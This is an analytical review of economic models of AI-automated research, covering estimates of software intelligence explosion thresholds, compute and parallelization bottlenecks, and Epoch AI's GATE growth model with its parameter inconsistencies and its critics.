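*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the publication-based estimates to calculate how fast AI progress could accelerate. Averaging the results for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months, provided that r stays the same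 and nothing else slows progress.

That timetable depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope to estimate the ratio r reliably from the data, even though they can't reliably estimate λ and β separately. But with the same r and a λ of 0.4, as in chess, a tenfold acceleration would take about four and a half years.

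### Computing power for experiments

All these projections assume that more AI researchers are enough to increase research effort. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software-only explosion the stock of chips is fixed. Ho and Whitfill model this by making effective research effort depend on both:

F = K^0.67 · L^0.33

K is the computing power available for experiments and L is research labour. When AI does the research, L grows in proportion to A while K stays the same. Doubling software efficiency then multiplies F by only 2^0.33, or 1.26, instead of doubling it as E = cA would. The feedback accelerates only if 0.33 × r is above 1, so r must exceed 3. Multiplying by 0.33 reduces the language-model estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6 and the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to about 0.3.

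This formula slows progress but sets no upper limit on research effort. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other, fixed computing power does impose a limit. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that if the substitution parameter ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

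A 30-fold increase would still fit a year's progress into less than two weeks, at least until further ideas became harder to find. But the limit equals w^(1/ρ), where w is the weight on computing power, and it is very sensitive to both w and ρ. With w at 0.5, it is 32 at ρ = −0.2 but only 2 at ρ = −1. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67, it is below 8 even at ρ = −0.2.

Another reply, from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double and the threshold is again r = 1.

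Whitfill accepts this argument if total effective computing power is what matters, but he doesn't think it works if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. More efficient software reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but it also lets developers train more advanced models on the same chips. If the experiments needed to improve those models grow in proportion, the number a company can run stays the same.

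There is limited evidence on how well research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate that the two substitute for each other if the size of experiments doesn't matter, but are strong complements if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions.

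The usefulness of small experiments may therefore matter more than the exact value of r. If small experiments are a poor guide to large models, software-only feedback could stall even with r well above 1. The historical estimates can't settle this, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains attributed to software in these estimates may have depended on more computing power. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make.

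### Dividing research among many workers

If each research step depends on the last, a million AI researchers could not finish a million steps at once, even with unlimited computing power. Jones's equation does not include this limit. A λ below 1 allows for duplicated work, but each tenfold increase in researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion. At λ = 0.4, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 16 times faster, and a million times as many make it 251 times faster. The equation therefore implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

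In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, adds another input: the technology for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is software that lets AI agents work as a team.

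In a simplified version of his idea, P is the amount of research effort that this technology can put to use at one time. The smaller of E and P then determines progress:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · min(E, P)^λ

Suppose P grows in proportion to A^p, while E = cA as before. If p is at least 1, P grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the usual threshold applies. If p is below 1, P eventually becomes the limit, and the growth rate varies with A^(pλ−β). Progress then still accelerates if p is above 1/r, but more slowly than when p is at least 1. If p equals 1/r, the growth rate is constant.

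With Chan and colleagues' average values, 1/r is about 0.72. If p were 0.85 and the limit applied from the start, each doubling would take 12 per cent less time than the last, instead of 24 per cent less. Progress would take almost three years to become ten times faster, instead of 17 months. At p = 0.72, progress would never accelerate.

Limits on parallel work could therefore delay an explosion or prevent one, depending on a number nobody has measured. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion. Coordinating AI researchers may be much easier than coordinating people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. This could raise P sharply when AI takes over research, but only once. However, copies tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of having more of them.

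In Trammell's model, r > 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. His accompanying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also proposes studying past improvements to see which could have been found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

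### Feedback between research fields

AI could also speed up research outside software, which might make an explosion possible even if software research alone could not cause one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

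Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that research effort in each field is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Progress then accelerates when the two values of r add up to more than 1. With a software r of 0.83, as in chess, the r for chips would need to exceed 0.17. This simple case ignores the time it takes to build and deploy new chips.

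In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of research elsewhere. Fast enough automation can overcome the bottleneck from tasks that AI can't yet do, but limits on parallel work would remain even after AI had taken over every task. Trammell says that the models economists and AI forecasters had used up to July 2026 left out these limits.

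## The GATE model: what it assumes about research and what it predicts

GATE puts research equations like those in the last section into a model of the world economy, in which AI investment and output each increase the other. The simulations start in 2025, and anyone can run them on Epoch's website with other assumptions.

### From investment to automation

In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker called a social planner takes the place of competing firms. Each year, the planner divides world output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner knows exactly how AI will develop and chooses the plan that makes people's consumption over time as valuable as possible.

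Investment in AI produces effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Better software improves every chip in use, but hardware advances apply only to new chips. Supply bottlenecks make rapid expansion expensive. With the default settings, the formula in *GATE* implies that adding as much computing power in a year as already exists costs ten times what the same chips would cost without them.

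The planner uses part of the effective compute to train AI. The largest training run at the start took 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. AI can do 10 per cent of all tasks until training reaches about 10^30.5 operations. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5. Epoch took the figure for full automation from an estimate based on the human brain and evolution, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. Running a trained model for longer can substitute for up to about 300 times more training.

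The rest of the effective compute runs AI workers. A worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. At the model's initial efficiency, that is a tenth of a cent's worth of chips for the easiest task and $1 million's worth for the hardest. AI and human workers then produce output together with other capital:

Y = A · L^0.65 · K^0.35

A is TFP, K is capital other than chips, and L combines the labour on all tasks. The default substitution parameter ρ for combining tasks is −0.65, so tasks that AI can't yet do limit L.

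### How research improves hardware and software

Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations a year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. Software efficiency, S, starts at 1. Each follows Jones's equation with an extra factor for its ceiling:

(1/H)(dH/dt) = θ_H · H^(−β_H) · I_H^(λ_H) · Λ_H

(1/S)(dS/dt) = θ_S · S^(−β_S) · I_S^(λ_S) · Λ_S

I is research spending in dollars. (Epoch writes β as φ here, and uses β for the planner's discount rate.) The factor Λ falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling:

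Λ_H = log(H_max/H) / log(H_max/H_0)

H_0 is the starting level, and Λ_S has the same form. By default, hardware can become 100,000 times more efficient and software 10,000 times. When software has improved 100-fold, it is halfway to its ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so Λ_S halves software's growth rate.

To get λ, Epoch multiplies the chess estimate of 0.4 by 0.35, because part of any extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more research. This gives 0.14 for both hardware and software. To get β, Epoch divides 0.4 by the returns to research labour, which it puts at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. This gives 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software. The returns per dollar are therefore about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software, much lower than the returns to labour. In the long run, and far from the ceilings, doubling research spending makes hardware 3.5 times as efficient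 and software 1.36 times as efficient.

*GATE* gives conflicting values for some of its defaults. The text sets software λ at 0.14, but the software table lists 0.0625, which is outside its permitted range of 0.14 to 1. In the hardware table, the range starts at 0.0625 and the default is 0.14, so the default and lower bound were probably swapped in the software table. The software ceiling is 10,000 in the table but 100,000 in the text. Initial spending on software research is $5 billion in the table and $10 billion in the text, although the calculation that follows in the text gives $5 billion. Epoch AI's online documentation uses 0.14, 10,000 and $5 billion.

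The documentation also conflicts with the paper by listing returns of 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software next to a λ of 0.14, without reducing them. Taken literally, these values make β only 0.027 for hardware and 0.112 for software. The documentation may be more accurate on hardware because, by its account, Tom Davidson, the source of the 5.2, measured research in dollars. If he did, the paper's conversion from labour to dollars discounts the hardware returns twice.

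### What Romer's case would change

Users can't choose Romer's case, because the permitted range for β is 0.01 to 1 for hardware and 0.1 to 1 for software. But the equations show how much difference it would make. If research spending stays constant and the initial growth rates are 27.5 per cent for hardware and 70 per cent for software, a 100-fold improvement takes:

| Values of β | Hardware | Software |
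|---|---|---|
| Paper's defaults (0.077 and 0.32) | 26 years | 23 years |
| Documentation (0.027 and 0.112) | 23 years | 12 years |
| Romer's case (both 0) | 21 years | 9 years |

Setting β to 0 changes little for hardware because its default β is already close to zero. For software, it cuts the time by more than half, but using the documentation's figures instead of the paper's also produces over half of that reduction.

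Spending rises steeply in the simulations, so λ matters too. In Romer's model λ is 1, which GATE allows. Ten times the spending makes progress ten times faster when λ is 1, but only 38 per cent faster when λ is 0.14. A user can therefore come close to Romer's case in the early years by setting λ to 1 and β to its minimum.

Near the ceilings, the choice of β no longer matters because Λ reduces efficiency growth to zero regardless. In Romer's case, hardware and software would just reach the same ceilings sooner.

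### What "semi-endogenous" leaves out

GATE applies Jones's equation only to AI hardware and software, and the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) stays constant throughout the simulation. In the model, AI can take over the work of making medicines or cars, but it can't do research that improves how they are made.

*GATE* leaves out TFP growth and acknowledges that this may make its growth predictions too low. Epoch left it out because, for many parameter values, it would make growth hyperbolic, and a planner can't easily compare plans that all lead to unlimited consumption. The hyperbolic growth would follow from the review's condition, r + d > 1. With the default settings, doubling AI workers and other capital doubles output once AI can do every task, so d is 1 and any positive return to economy-wide research would meet the condition.

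After full automation, better hardware and software can make growth accelerate even without TFP growth, because they make AI workers cheaper. Once hardware and software reach their ceilings, growth comes only from accumulating chips and other capital. *GATE* calls this "AK-style" growth, after the equation Y = A·K. Output then grows at a steady rate that depends on how much the planner saves. Unlike in Jones's model, this growth doesn't depend on the population, so in this respect GATE is closer to fully endogenous growth than its label suggests.

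This phase would end when waste heat limited the use of more chips, and growth would then slow. But that limit is far away. With the default settings and software at its ceiling, it would allow enough computing power to run about 2 × 10^18 AI workers on the hardest tasks, more than 500 million for each human worker today.

According to its documentation, GATE probably makes poor predictions near and after full automation. For example, the model's planner stops training AI once AI can do everything humans can, although more capable AI might still be valuable.

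### What the simulations predict

Potlogea and Ho report that, with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth passes 30 per cent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. The model predicts that world output will grow by 23 per cent in 2027.

The review's formula for partial automation helps explain why growth rises so early. Suppose that AI goes from doing 10 per cent of tasks to doing 30 per cent, with ample computing power for all of them and no change in other capital. Output then rises by:

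| | Workers move to other tasks | Workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| Default bottleneck (ρ = −0.65) | 51% | 29% |
| Strongest permitted bottleneck (ρ = −5) | 22% | 3% |

A rise of 51 per cent means average growth of 23 per cent a year if it takes two years, but only 4 per cent if it takes ten. The early surge therefore depends on how quickly AI spreads from task to task, which the planner speeds up by investing heavily. Potlogea and Ho put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. They explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and that AI would capture much of this after full automation, so reaching full automation sooner is worth a great deal.

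Epoch considers the 2027 prediction "far too aggressive to be plausible" and added three optional features that can moderate the results. One makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, as companies do when others benefit from their discoveries. Another makes investors unsure whether AI will ever automate more than a certain share of tasks. The third prevents workers whose tasks AI takes over from moving to other tasks.

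With all three features switched on, growth still reaches 12 per cent when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. In this run, the planner acts as if research were a tenth as effective as it is, and investors think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can automate at most 30 per cent of tasks. The research and investor features together reduce initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output.

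The combined run keeps ρ at its default, so it is only partial evidence that bottlenecks matter little. In the table above, the gain is still more than 20 per cent with either stronger bottlenecks or immobile workers, but it almost disappears with both. Potlogea and Ho point out that complete immobility is an extreme assumption, but a run with stronger bottlenecks and limited worker movement would still be a harder test.

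### GATE and the world in 2026

GATE's outputs show what would happen under given assumptions. Epoch AI states that they are not its forecasts, and it considers their general pattern more reliable than their numbers. They can still be compared with what has happened since the simulation's starting date.

World output has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year on average, according to Epoch's announcement of *GATE*. Growth has not jumped in 2026 on the scale that GATE predicts, and it would have to rise more than sevenfold in 2027 to match the model's default run.

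AI investment is even further from the simulation. Buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, or $240 billion at an annual rate. That is about a hundredth of GATE's $25 trillion, although GATE's figure also includes research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. At GATE's price of $40,000 per H100, those shipments would have cost $80 billion. Other companies sell AI chips too, but total quarterly spending would have to be almost 80 times that amount to match GATE's $25 trillion a year.

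Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also suggest investors may see problems the model omits, such as future regulation or the cost of robots, and say they can't identify the main cause. The second explanation deserves at least as much weight, since a planner who knows full automation is coming has a much stronger reason to invest than any real company does.

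GATE predicts 23 per cent growth in 2027 for a world that has invested trillions of dollars in AI, which the real world has not done. Slower growth that year would therefore be evidence against GATE's description of how investors behave, but it wouldn't show whether the equations for research and automation are wrong.

### Criticism from economists

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, calls it "an impressive achievement" and recommends publication. He particularly likes that it treats hardware and software improvements differently. His main disagreement is with the idea of accumulating labour, because an AI worker is a program that people switch on and off, and the economy really accumulates chips and algorithms. *GATE* acknowledges that the term is a metaphor and argues that other ways of modelling AI would give similar predictions.

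Golub's concern about ρ matters more for the results. GATE keeps ρ fixed, but the relationship between people and AI may change as AI improves. For instance, AI that does routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. He thinks this could alter many of the model's qualitative predictions. He also notes that new tasks may appear as AI takes over old ones. *GATE* lists both simplifications among its limitations but doesn't estimate their effect.

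In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of more than 20 per cent growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell argues that even if AI could do all non-physical work tomorrow, only about a quarter of jobs could change without new equipment, and two years is too short to build that equipment. GATE has no separate stage for building robots. It also lets AI start doing a task as soon as automating it is technically possible and worth the computing power, although companies often take years to reorganise around a new technology.

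Benzell also objects to using the same ρ for every pair of tasks, because a few tasks that are hard to replace can hold back an economy even when most are easy to replace. He recommends setting ρ further below zero. Judging by the table above, this change would matter most if workers also had trouble changing jobs.

Benzell and Fradkin found that they couldn't produce a slow scenario. Even with the highest permitted requirement for full automation, world growth reached 10 per cent in 2030. Epoch notes in its documentation that users can limit how many tasks AI will ever automate, but that this usually makes little difference until automation reaches the limit. That doesn't answer the objection, which is about the next few years. If every permitted setting produces rapid growth, the result is robust partly because of which settings Epoch permits.

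### Criticism from the other side

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks GATE's predictions are too conservative. Its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median expectation. In his view, its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people, including at research.

Potlogea and Ho agree that GATE practically rules out a software-only explosion. They say that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 per cent a year. This is because progress in GATE's research equation depends on dollars spent, not on the number or ability of AI researchers. At λ = 0.14, spending the world's entire output on software research would make progress only about four times faster than at the start, even if ideas didn't get harder to find.

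*GATE* defends measuring research in dollars on the grounds that human labour will matter less as AI takes over research. But the default λ stays at 0.14 throughout the simulation, a low value partly because doubling research spending buys less than twice as much research. Once AI can do research, better software and cheaper chips should let each dollar buy far more research. GATE includes this effect for ordinary work but not for research, so it can't be used as evidence against a software-only explosion.

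Potlogea and Ho argue that criticism from both directions supports moderate confidence. They consider it a mistake to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. That is reasonable, but the two sets of omissions affect growth at different times, so they don't simply cancel out. Slow adoption and a shortage of robots would reduce growth mainly in the next few years, when GATE's predictions are least plausible. AI-driven research would raise growth mainly later, once AI could do much of the work. GATE could therefore greatly overestimate growth in the late 2020s and still underestimate it after AI takes over research.
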